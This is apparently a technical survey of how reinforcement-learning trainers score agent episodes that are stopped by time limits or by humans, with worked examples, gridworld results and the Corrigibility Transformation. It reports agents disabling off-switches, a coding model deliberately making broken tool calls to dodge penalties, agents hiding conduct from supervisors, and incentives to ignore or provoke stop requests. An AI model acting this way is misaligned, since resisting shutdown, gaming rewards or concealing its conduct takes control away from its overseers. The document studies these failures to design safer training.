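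The method generated 22.5% more tokens per second on average, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by an average of 2.1 points across 12 comparisons. Most of that rise came from two comparisons with the smaller model on one dataset, which gained 8.2 and 12.8 points. The other ten gained an average of 0.4 points, ranging from −1.6 to +2.6. Zhou and colleagues report that response lengths rose suddenly and sharply late in several of the ordinary runs, which may explain the two large gaps. The results suggest that resuming rollouts does little harm here, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy. In *RollVerify*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that the out-of-date samples may hurt final accuracy, and propose checking and repairing them before training.

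Even when rollouts can be resumed, the start of a run is biased toward short ones because they finish first. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that training on rollouts in order of arrival could teach the model a false link between length and reward. Its system generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, sorts them into bins by length, and draws one rollout from each bin for every training batch.

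### Which tokens need correction

Tokens that the current model sampled need no correction. For a token from an older version, the trainer can weight its contribution by

w_t = π_now(token t) / π_v(t)(token t)

where v(t) is the version that generated token t. If the old model gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.5. A resumed rollout may need a different denominator for each of its parts. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, a manual page for another training library, recommends turning on this kind of correction whenever partial rollouts are in use.

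The weight of a whole rollout is the product of its token weights, so it can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. verl's *Rollout Correction* therefore describes how to cap large weights and how to mask tokens or whole sequences whose ratios fall outside set bounds. Small differences accumulate over a long response, so bounds on the product may reject long rollouts more often than short ones and bring back the length bias that resuming avoids.

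Solar Open 2's system also masks tokens that are too old, but keeps the rest of the rollout. Because the oldest tokens come first, the model may learn from the end of a long solution without learning from its opening steps. If some rollouts in a group become invalid but more than half remain valid, the system duplicates valid ones to restore the group's original size. With five valid rollouts out of eight, it adds three copies. If the missing rollouts were the longest, the copies give extra weight to shorter responses.

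### Estimating the unfinished remainder

When a cut is not part of the task, another option, used in research on games and simulated robots, is to estimate what the rest of the episode would have earned. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes a true ending, after which there can be no more reward, from a time limit that interrupts the episode. The learning target for the last step is its reward, r, at a true ending and r + γ · V(s′) at a time limit, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the agent has reached and γ discounts later rewards. In a gridworld with two goals, an agent trained this way learned to go for the more rewarding goal every time, while one that treated the limit as an ending did not. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same change on simulated movement tasks, particularly two in which agents often reach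 the limit. For a language model, if a critic gave an interrupted rollout a 60% chance of success, the target would be 0.6 instead of 0. GRPO has no critic to make that estimate, and the estimate is appropriate only if the deployed model will have more time to finish.

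## Whether episodes stopped by a human should be masked in the same way

When a person stops an agent partway through a task, the trainer faces much the same problem as after a crash, because the episode is unfinished and has no obvious score. The person may have spotted a mistake, but they may also have changed their mind, found the answer elsewhere or needed the machine for something else.

The argument for masking an episode stopped by a human resembles the one for masking a crash. The agent did not fail, because it never had the chance to finish. A reward of 0 would make everything it wrote less likely, including its decision to stop when asked, and over many episodes the agent could learn that stop requests lower its reward. Masking appears to avoid this, since the stopped episode then makes none of the agent's behavior more or less likely.

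Interruptions are common enough in real use for the choice to matter when training on it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in about 4.5% of turns. The average session in the dataset has about 13 user prompts, so this rate would mean roughly one interruption for every two sessions. Some interruptions end the task, while in others the user only stops the agent to give a new instruction.

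### What each treatment teaches about obeying

In a hypothetical group of eight episodes of the same task, four run undisturbed, and two of those succeed. In the other four, a person tells the agent to stop. The agent complies in two and produces no result, but in the other two it carries on and succeeds. The grader checks only the finished work, so every success gets a reward of 1, including the two in which the agent carried on after being told to stop.

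If complying scores 0 and the trainer masks nothing, the eight rewards sum to 4 and the baseline is 4/8 = 0.5. Carrying on gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and complying gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Masking only the loss on the two stopped episodes keeps the baseline at 0.5, so carrying on still gets +0.5, but complying now gets 0. Fully excluding them leaves six episodes, four of them successful, which raises the baseline to 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and reduces the advantage for carrying on to +0.33.

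| Treatment | Undisturbed success | Undisturbed failure | Carried on and succeeded | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying scores 0, no mask | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Loss-only masking of episodes that ended in a stop | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Full exclusion of episodes that ended in a stop | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Full exclusion of every episode with a stop request | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

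The masks in the second and third rows protect compliant episodes from a penalty, but they depend on how the episode ended. An agent that ignores a request to stop ends its episode normally, so the trainer keeps that episode and drops the ones in which the agent complied.

This affects compliance even though the compliant episodes contribute no gradient. After a request, the agent either complies or carries on, and the two probabilities sum to 1, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. Let c be the probability of complying, and suppose a single parameter controls it through the logistic function. The average update to that parameter per stop request is

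c(1 − c) · (A_comply − A_carry on)

With c = 0.5, the update is −0.25 without a mask, −0.125 with loss-only masking and −0.083 with full exclusion. A negative update makes the model less likely to comply. Loss-only masking halves this effect and full exclusion cuts it to a third, but neither removes it. If the trainer averages over only the unmasked episodes, both masked updates are a third larger in magnitude.

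The result also depends on how often carrying on succeeds. If only one of the two defiant episodes had succeeded, they would have had the same success rate as the undisturbed ones. Under full exclusion, their advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Under loss-only masking, the baseline would be 3/8 and their advantages +0.625 and −0.375, which average to +0.125. Training would still favor carrying on in that case, because the zeros from the compliant episodes lower the baseline.

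This is the same pressure to finish that made loss-only masking preferable to full exclusion for truncated rollouts, except that finishing here means ignoring the person who stops the episode rather than staying within a budget.

Under full exclusion, carrying on after an interruption becomes more likely only if it succeeds more often than uninterrupted work. That could happen if people tend to interrupt late, when the agent has nearly finished. If they mostly interrupt agents that are going wrong, carrying on could become less likely. In either case, the direction of the update depends on test results, not on whether the person wanted the work to continue.

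### Masking by ending or by delivery

The trainer can avoid this asymmetry by masking every episode in which someone delivered a stop request, whatever the agent did next. In the group of eight, this mask removes all four interrupted episodes, as the last row of the table shows. The trainer then computes the baseline from the four uninterrupted episodes, and neither continuing nor complying with the request receives any gradient.

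Masking episodes stopped by a human neither rewards the agent for ignoring stop requests nor trains it to comply with them, so an agent that ignores half of all stop requests gets no correction from these episodes.

A delivery-triggered mask also requires the system that runs the episode to record separately whether a stop request was delivered, because the termination reason doesn't show this. An agent that ignores the request and then submits its work gets the termination reason "voluntary finish", the same as an agent that nobody interrupted.

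Full exclusion suits this purpose better than loss-only masking. If the agent carried on and succeeded in all four interrupted episodes, loss-only masking would let those successes raise the baseline to 6/8 = 0.75. A success in an uninterrupted episode would then get an advantage of +0.25, and a failure −0.75. The agent's response to the request would get no direct gradient, but it would still distort what the agent learned from the uninterrupted episodes.

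Removing interrupted episodes is harmless to the rest of training only if stop requests arrive independently of what the agent was doing. Real users are more likely to intervene when they dislike what they see, so their requests do not meet this condition. A developer can meet it by simulating the requests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), an evaluation of web-browsing agents, records an agent's complete attempt at a task, then replays it and inserts a new user message after a preset proportion of the actions. Those messages change the user's request rather than tell the agent to stop, but a trainer could time stop requests in the same way.

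### Conduct before the stop

In a second made-up example, the agent's conduct affects its chance of being stopped. The agent can use a risky method, such as editing a live database directly, or a careful one, such as testing the change on a copy first. When it uses the risky method, a person stops it half the time, and it always complies. If nobody intervenes, the risky method succeeds. Nobody stops the agent when it uses the careful method, but that method succeeds only 80% of the time.

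Let q be the share of episodes in which the agent uses the risky method. A person stops 0.5q of all episodes, so 1 − 0.5q finish. The share that succeed is

0.5q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.3q

If stopped episodes score 0, training maximises this quantity. It falls as q rises, from 0.8 to 0.5, so the zero favours care.

Full exclusion maximises the success rate among episodes that nobody stopped:

(0.8 − 0.3q) / (1 − 0.5q)

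The derivative with respect to q is 0.1 / (1 − 0.5q)², which is positive for every q, so training always pushes the agent towards the risky method. The quantity rises from 0.8 when the agent is always careful to 1 when it always takes the risk.

For loss-only masking, the baseline is the average over all episodes, b = 0.8 − 0.3q. A risky episode finishes half the time, with an advantage of 1 − b, and otherwise contributes nothing. Its average contribution is

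0.5 · (1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.15q

A careful episode always finishes, and its average contribution is

0.8 − b = 0.3q

The difference is 0.1 − 0.15q, which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. Training therefore moves the agent, from either side, toward using the risky method in two thirds of episodes. The general formula for actor-only filtering from Zhou and colleagues changes sign at the same value of q.

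| Share of risky episodes | Episodes stopped | Success among all episodes | Success among episodes not stopped | Loss-only push toward the risky method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% | +0.10 |
| 1/3 | 17% | 70% | 84% | +0.05 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 60% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | −0.05 |

A developer who used full exclusion and watched only the success rate of unstopped episodes would see it climb from 80% to 100%, even though people would be stopping half of all episodes and the agent would be completing fewer tasks than before. A delivery-triggered mask wouldn't help, because the agent obeys every request in this example and both triggers therefore remove the same episodes.

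Masking episodes that a person stopped creates the same selection effect as in the scheduler example. Here it also discards the person's decision to stop, which may be the best available evidence that the model's method was unacceptable.

A reward of zero counts the stop as one failed task, not as evidence of this kind either. If the person caught the risky method only 10% of the time, it would succeed in 90% of episodes and beat the careful one even with the zero. The two methods break even at a 20% chance of being stopped. A zero therefore discourages risky conduct only when people stop it often enough to outweigh its advantage.

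The two examples also favour different treatments. Scoring stopped episodes as 0 creates the strongest incentive to ignore the request, but it is the only one of the three treatments that always favours the careful method here. Masking weakens both the penalty for obeying the request and the penalty for provoking the stop.

### How a stop request differs from a length limit

When a rollout reaches the length limit, the software ends it, and the model cannot refuse. A trainer that masks truncated rollouts therefore masks every rollout that reaches the limit. A human's stop request ends an episode only if the agent complies, so a mask triggered by that ending misses the episodes in which the agent refused to stop.

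An interrupt button that halts the software lies between the two. The first example does not apply because the agent cannot continue. The second still applies because a person decided when to press the button, possibly in response to what the agent did.

A request also gives an agent information it can use. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that picks up something unpleasant. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Thorstad argues that an AI agent's preferences could change in the same way. A human's attempt to shut the agent down is evidence that continuing may lead to a bad outcome, and continuing after a request to stop also means something different from continuing without one.

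The grader in the first example runs the tests on the finished work and gives a reward of 1 whether or not the agent did what the person asked. No mask can change how that reward is computed, so a developer would have to change the grader or exclude the interrupted episodes from the loss, as the delivery-triggered mask does.

An agent can anticipate both length limits and stops, but it may learn to respond to them very differently. The usual way to avoid a length limit is to finish sooner, which many developers want. An agent can avoid a stop by working more carefully, or by making its conduct harder for the person to notice. Suppose hiding a risky method reduced the agent's chance of being stopped from 50% to 10%. If stops scored 0, hiding would raise the expected reward of a risky episode from 0.5 to 0.9.

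Masking rewards concealment less than a zero reward does. For an agent that has so far always been careful, the baseline is 0.8, and each finished risky episode has an advantage of 0.2. Hiding the method raises its average contribution from 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This gain of 0.08 is a fifth of the gain under a zero reward, which is the best argument for masking in these examples.

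Concealment is a realistic concern, at least in coding. Baumann and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. That figure does not show that the agents were trying to avoid being stopped, or that any particular reward caused the behaviour.

Masking has the opposite weakness, since an agent may benefit from provoking a stop. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the agent has only a 20% chance of succeeding in its current attempt. Continuing has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, whereas a masked stop gives 0. The agent could avoid the likely penalty by proposing something alarming or suggesting that the user call off the task.

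A deployed coding model has exploited a similar rule. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on interactions with users. The team originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. The team fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

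Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The team says the rate of editing fell steeply when this was left unchecked, so it changed the reward. Neither case involved a stop request, but they show that a model can learn to end or delay an attempt in whatever way the reward fails to penalise, and a masked stop would be another such way.

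Penalising every episode that a human stops would be a poor fix, because it would also penalise agents that did good work and obeyed a user who had changed their mind. A penalty is reasonable for a broken tool call, which is always the model's error.

Definitions of good shutdown behaviour differ on whether an agent may provoke a stop. Under Thorstad's definition, an agent shuts down when requested, does not prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An earlier definition by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, also required that the agent not try to cause a shutdown. Thorstad drops this condition because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to invite a shutdown. That reason does not apply to an agent that provokes a stop to escape a low score, so Thornley's condition remains useful in training.

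Whether a neutral mask is good enough depends partly on what the agent learns in other training. Thorstad argues that models generalise from related situations, so an agent trained elsewhere to follow instructions might obey stop requests even if these episodes never reward it for doing so. A mask triggered by delivery of the stop request would then leave that behaviour mostly unchanged. But he also accepts that more experience with shutdown requests during training would improve safety, and masking every interrupted episode prevents the agent from learning anything from that experience.

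### Masking only what follows the request

Masking a whole episode can waste a lot of data. If a person stops an agent at turn 90, a full mask discards the 90 turns before the request as well as the agent's response to it. A partial mask would keep the earlier turns and drop only what came after the request.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) used a mask of this kind when training a simulated drone to reach its destination while avoiding other aircraft. A supervisor, standing in for a remote pilot or an onboard safety system, sometimes took over the steering temporarily. During a takeover, the drone's policy kept outputting turn commands, but the aircraft followed the supervisor's commands instead.

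A turn that the aircraft never made can't have earned the reward that followed. The trainer therefore sets the advantage for that step to zero:

Ã_t = A_t, if the policy controlled the aircraft at step t

Ã_t = 0, if a supervisor controlled it

The trainer computes the advantages before it applies the mask, so what happens during a takeover can still affect the credit given to the steps before it. The critic trains on the whole flight. During training, the time, duration and type of takeover are random and don't depend on how well the drone is flying, which avoids the selection problem in the second example.

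In tests, the best of three new network designs reduced collisions after a takeover by 74% compared with a standard design. Conrad and colleagues trained both designs with the mask, so this result is little evidence of the mask's effect. They did not compare the mask with one that covers whole flights.

The reason for their mask also doesn't apply to a language agent that receives a stop request. The supervisor's commands replace the drone's, so the drone's policy didn't produce them, much as a language model doesn't write a tool's output. But the language agent writes its own response to the request, and masking that response removes from the loss the tokens that show whether it obeyed.

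The trainer would still need a score for the work before the request. Using the episode's final result as that score can reward defiance again. In the group of eight, the work before a refusal would get +0.5 and the work before compliance would get −0.5, even if the agent had done the same thing up to that point. Anything early in the episode that predicted a refusal would become more likely, such as a plan that commits the agent to finishing the task no matter what.

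The trainer could instead give the earlier work a score of 0 whenever a request arrives, regardless of what the agent does next. The group's rewards would then sum to 2, the baseline would be 0.25, and the work before every request would get −0.25, so the agent would gain nothing by disobeying. In the second example, this rule would favour the careful method as strongly as an ordinary zero does. But the agent would still have an incentive to hide risky conduct, and the rule would penalise good work when the user stopped the agent for an unrelated reason. If requests arrived independently of conduct, those penalties would mostly weaken the update without changing its direction.

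A third choice is to estimate how the episode would have ended without the request, as some trainers do for time limits. In the group of eight, if the estimate were 0.5 for every interrupted episode, the earlier work would get an advantage of 0 whether or not the agent obeyed. But in the second example, a critic trained on uninterrupted episodes would learn that the risky method always succeeds, and would score a stopped risky episode at 1, compared with an average of 0.8 for careful ones. Training would then favour the risky method by 0.2 per episode, at least as much as under full exclusion. This estimate assumes that the stop was unrelated to the quality of the work, which is often untrue when a person made the decision.

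A partial mask can therefore save useful data and avoid directly rewarding defiance, but it doesn't settle what a stop should imply about the work before it.

### Scoring in published training recipes

Published recipes for training language agents do not appear to specify how to score an episode stopped by a user, though technical reports from commercial developers may. Cursor trains Composer with rewards derived from billions of tokens of user interactions, which must include such episodes, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training made the model's edits slightly more likely to stay in the codebase and slightly reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages, but they do not explain how they score interrupted sessions.

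The closest published recipe is *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains personal agents on their users' reactions. A language-model judge reads each of the agent's outputs along with what came next, such as a user's reply or a tool result. It scores the output +1 if the task progressed, −1 if the user asked for a correction or a repeat, and 0 if the reaction was ambiguous. The system has only one response to each prompt, so the trainer uses the score directly as the advantage.

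The judge's instructions don't mention stop requests. A judge could treat "stop" as a sign that the previous action was unwanted and score that action −1. It could also treat the message as ambiguous and score the action 0, which would have the same effect on that part of the update as a mask. Either way, the score applies to what the agent did before the request.

The score for what the agent does after the request is more worrying. The judge sees the agent's output and the next event, but not the earlier conversation, so it would not see the request. If the agent ignored the request and ran a command successfully, the next event would be a working tool result, which the judge is instructed to score positively. If the agent stopped and the user then left, there would be no next event to score. On this reading, the system could reward ignoring the request while giving no signal for stopping,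 which would reproduce the asymmetry of an ending-triggered mask within a single turn. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this case, and they tested the personal agents with simulated users.

Stopped sessions could also receive low scores without a developer intending it. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and they suggest that these ratings could help train reward models. They inspected the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored between 2 and 15, and found that one of the most common problems was users interrupting and ending the session before the agent delivered anything useful. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably give stopped sessions a score close to zero, even when the agent stopped as soon as the user asked.

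## Training rules that give a stopped episode a value

Researchers began studying how to score stopped episodes years before language agents were common, mostly using robots and small simulated worlds. They kept the episodes and tried to set their value so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding a stop. These rules differ in how much the trainer must estimate, and some give the agent an incentive to get itself stopped.

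### Learning as if interruptions never came

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep a learning agent from preventing or seeking interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore walking time, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes carried in.

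Under their condition, *safe interruptibility*, an agent that people have interrupted many times should still learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as an override of the agent's action. At each step, the agent follows

π_int(a) = θ · I · π_stop(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a)

where π is its own policy, π_stop is the imposed behaviour (such as standing still), I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the override takes effect.

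Whether the agent learns to avoid overrides depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two older methods that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the new state and a_next is the action the agent takes there. When the robot steps outside and an override shuts it down, Q-learning still values that step by the best available action, which is carrying boxes. It records the zero reward against the shutdown action only. Sarsa uses the value of the forced shutdown, so every interruption lowers the value it assigns to going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa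 is not, but a developer can fix it, for example by updating with the action the agent would have chosen instead of the forced one.

The exploration condition makes training less safe because the override must sometimes fail, even after someone presses the button. If it always worked outside, the robot would never carry a box and could not learn the value of carrying one. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ = 1 − c′/log(t) at step t. With c′ at its maximum of 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps.

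Developers mostly train language models with policy gradients. These methods have the same problem as Sarsa because the reward that drives each update includes the effect of the stop. For example, suppose a GRPO group has four robot episodes inside and four outside, and two of the outside ones are stopped. The rewards average 0.55, so the inside episodes have an average advantage of +0.05 and the outside ones −0.05, and training makes the robot more likely to stay inside. GRPO can't correct for this because it doesn't estimate what the robot could have earned outside without the stops.

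Removing the stopped episodes would fix this example because the rain doesn't depend on how well the robot works. But Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias.

Yudkowsky's 2017 wiki page *Interruptibility* describes Orseau and Armstrong's idea roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly its expected reward. A critic could supply that expected reward, but in the earlier database example its estimate was higher for the risky method. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by assuming that the operator has already designed a correct reward function. A grader that gives full marks for risky edits to a live database does not meet that assumption.

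The override in safe interruptibility also leaves the agent no choice about stopping, like a button that halts the software. Safe interruptibility therefore does not teach an agent to obey a request that it could refuse.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tests the distinction in a small maze. To reach the goal, the agent must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends. It can first take a detour to press a button that disables this interruption. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An interrupted episode therefore scores about −100, so on average the agent gains far more by pressing the button than it loses on the few extra steps.

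The team trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, a policy-gradient agent, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on a small code change. When the interruption replaced the agent's chosen move with another, the trainer had to update the value of the move actually made. Updating the value of the chosen move would have wrongly attributed the effects of the interruption to the agent's choice. A language-agent trainer would similarly need to record which actions came from the model and which came from the software that stopped it.

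The benchmark scores safe behaviour by counting reward only from uninterrupted episodes. Leike and colleagues call this an imperfect approximation that could introduce a bias if it were used as a training objective. Training that excludes stopped episodes entirely uses much the same objective.

### Continuing the task in a simulation

Turning off learning during an interruption doesn't necessarily remove the agent's incentive to prevent the interruption. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that if turning off learning ends the trial, the agent loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining time. An agent that happens to block the interruption button gets a longer trial and more reward, so it may learn to block the button again. Hiding the button does not help, because even an agent that doesn't know the button exists can learn that locking a door leads to longer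 trials.

One proposal is to let the agent continue in a simulation. When someone presses the stop button, the software stops the physical robot and connects the agent's sensors and controls to a virtual copy of its surroundings. The agent continues to earn simulated reward and has no sign of the change. When the person releases the button, a frozen copy of the agent guides the robot back to its task while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The original resumes control once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has seen.

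The test used a gridworld, with 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The agent earned 10 points for every step at its workplace and lost 1 point for every step elsewhere.

| Condition | Total reward | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation during interruptions | 9,967 | No |
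| Simulation, but with immediate return to the robot | 9,758 | No |

With ordinary interruptions, disabling the button lowered the agent's score by only 22 points. In this last condition, moving the button and removing the 1-point penalty made the agent disable it every time. The agent with the full return procedure did not learn to disable the button.

The main difficulty is making a convincing simulation. Riedl and Harrison note that if the virtual task were easier than the real one, the agent might try to get itself interrupted. They also note that their method offers no guarantee against an agent that can inspect and change its own code. A code repository is easier to simulate than a warehouse, but the simulation would also have to reproduce any outside services and people the agent deals with.

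### Fixed bonuses for complying

A simpler rule gives the agent a fixed reward for complying with a stop. Suppose this reward is 0.6 and a completed task earns 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success loses 0.3 in expected reward by complying, so it has a reason to resist. An agent with a 20% chance gains 0.4, so it has a reason to provoke a stop. The rule is neutral only for an agent with exactly a 60% chance of success.

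A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, generalizes this point. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers the outcome where the button isn't pressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers the outcome where it is. A fixed bonus can change which outcome the agent prefers, but will rarely make it value the two equally.

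In 2015, Armstrong proposed giving an interrupted agent an adjustable reward to make up for the reward it loses. Riedl and Harrison object that the exact amount is hard to compute and that the trainer must also credit it to the right states. Otherwise, the agent could still learn a higher value for disabling the interruption button than for leaving it alone.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

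Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses the agent's own predictions to set the payment. The name comes from *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let authorised people correct it or shut it down. The method changes the original goal in three steps:

1. Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any stop request that arrives while the agent carries it out. Refusing costs nothing.
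2. A critic predicts the total return, under the original goal, of taking the action and refusing requests.
3. The agent receives this predicted return as soon as it chooses the action, with a small bonus if it chose to accept requests.

In symbols, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ · accept

where *accept* is 1 or 0 and δ is a positive bonus. The agent considers only this immediate payment when choosing, so a later shutdown cannot reduce it. The prediction still covers the long term, which lets the agent plan ahead.

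In a hypothetical case, going straight to a goal while refusing requests is worth 10, and a detour to disable the stop signal reduces this to 9. On the direct route, an agent that accepts requests has a 90% chance of being shut down before it reaches the goal. The bonus is 0.5.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
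| Go directly, accept requests | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the developer forbids refusal, the agent's best option is to disable the signal, which is worth 9 instead of 1. After the transformation, the agent goes directly and accepts.

The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept a stop request, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a stop. Its choice between accepting and refusing does not depend on an accurate critic, because both options give it the same predicted value. A bad prediction could still lead it to choose the wrong route. The bonus does not discourage the agent from preventing stops when doing so does not reduce its reward at all, so Hudson recommends designing the stop mechanism so that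 disrupting it reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

Adapting the rule to GRPO would make prediction errors more serious. In the earlier group of eight, carrying on after a request earned 1, while complying earned 0. If the trainer instead gave complying episodes a predicted return of 1 plus a bonus of 0.1, they would earn 1.1 and have the higher advantage, so training would favour complying. But if the predicted return were only 0.8, complying would earn 0.9 and training would favour carrying on. To avoid this, the trainer would have to add a critic and also reward episodes that carry on by their predicted returns instead of their test results.

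The transformation also doesn't teach the agent to avoid conduct that people would stop. In the database example, the risky method would succeed every time if the agent refused requests to stop, so the method's predicted return is 1, compared with 0.8 for the careful method. The agent would therefore choose the risky method and comply if someone objected. It would have no reason to hide what it was doing, which is an improvement on scoring stopped episodes as zero, but a person would still have to catch the mistake in time.

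### What the gridworld results show about bonuses

Hudson trained agents in a maze with two tiles that could shut them down, each with 90% probability. Only one tile was an authorised channel for shutdown requests, and the agent could refuse those requests. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. The reward for reaching the goal was 32. Hudson compared the transformation, with a bonus of 8, against ordinary training, two fixed rewards for shutting down when asked, and an agent that could not refuse. Hudson did 64 training runs for each configuration. The table shows results from two test mazes, one with both shutdown tiles active and one with only the authorised tile active.

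| Configuration | Accepted a stop, both tiles active | Accepted a stop, authorised tile only | Disabled the authorised tile, both active | Disabled the authorised tile, authorised tile only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.25% | 7.81% | 10.94% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 2 | 6.25% | 7.81% | 10.94% | 0% |
| Fixed reward of 128 | 9.38% | 9.38% | 10.94% | 0% |
| Refusal impossible | 0% | 1.56% | 62.50% | 79.69% |
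| Corrigibility Transformation | 89.06% | 92.19% | 3.12% | 0% |

The transformation performed about as well as possible, since an active tile sends a request only 90% of the time. When agents could not refuse, most disabled the tile, as the example above predicts. This is good evidence that removing an agent's ability to refuse can lead it to prevent the request from arriving.

The result for the reward of 128 is harder to interpret. That reward is four times the one for reaching the goal, so an agent that maximised reward would accept the shutdown, and would even step back onto the tile if no shutdown request came the first time. The trained agents did neither, and the large reward led agents to accept shutdown in only one or two more runs than ordinary training did.

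A likely reason is that the agents seldom discovered the reward. All of them first trained on 512 episodes that demonstrated refusal, and then had 1,024 episodes of their own. An agent that rarely accepts a shutdown rarely receives the 128 points, whereas the transformation gives its bonus immediately for any action that includes acceptance, even if no request arrives. The comparison therefore shows that the transformation is easier to learn in this maze, but not how agents would behave once they had fully learned the fixed reward.

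A second experiment supports this reading. Agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered a request to replace the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The fixed rewards were now 1 and 64, and each configuration had 32 training runs. The percentages below appear to be shares of test episodes in which the agent accepted an update.

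| Tiles containing fruit | Ordinary training | Fixed reward of 1 | Fixed reward of 64 | Refusal impossible | Corrigibility Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 96.4% | 30.0% | 97.7% |
| 40% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 88.0% | 47.9% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 64.5% | 95.0% |

The large fixed reward worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but did worse than it as fruit became scarcer. Hudson attributes this to the agent encountering the reward less often.

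It is less clear whether the large reward made agents seek out updates. The paper reports in its main text that they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, but in its appendix that they did not maximise reward by ignoring ripe fruit to get updated as soon as possible. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the experiment is weak evidence that bonuses cause agents to provoke stops.

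The agents that could not refuse updates learned something closer to concealment. They kept picking unripe fruit, which the updates were meant to correct, but mostly where doing so would not trigger an update. In the maps with the most fruit, they picked an average of 5.15 unsupervised unripe fruits per episode but only 0.33 supervised ones, although both kinds were equally common.

### Choosing episode lengths at random

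Thornley and colleagues try to make agents indifferent to how long an episode lasts. As Thorstad describes the approach, the agent should have preferences only between episodes of the same length. It should prefer collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one in the same number of steps, but have no preference between a two-step and a five-step episode. It then has no reason to resist a shutdown just to gain more time.

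Their reward, DReST, scores the agent relative to what is achievable in an episode of that length, and pays less when the agent keeps choosing the same length. They use two measures to evaluate the trained agent:

Neutrality = − Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · E[C | l] / E*[C | l]

P(l) is the probability that the agent brings about an episode of length l, C is the number of coins it collects, and E* is the most it could expect to collect in an episode of that length. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses every available length equally often.

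Suppose that episodes last two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends them to five. The agent can collect one coin in a short episode or two in a long one. An agent that always extends the episode and collects two coins has a usefulness of 1 but a neutrality of 0. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin averages only 1.5 coins, but its usefulness and neutrality are both 1.

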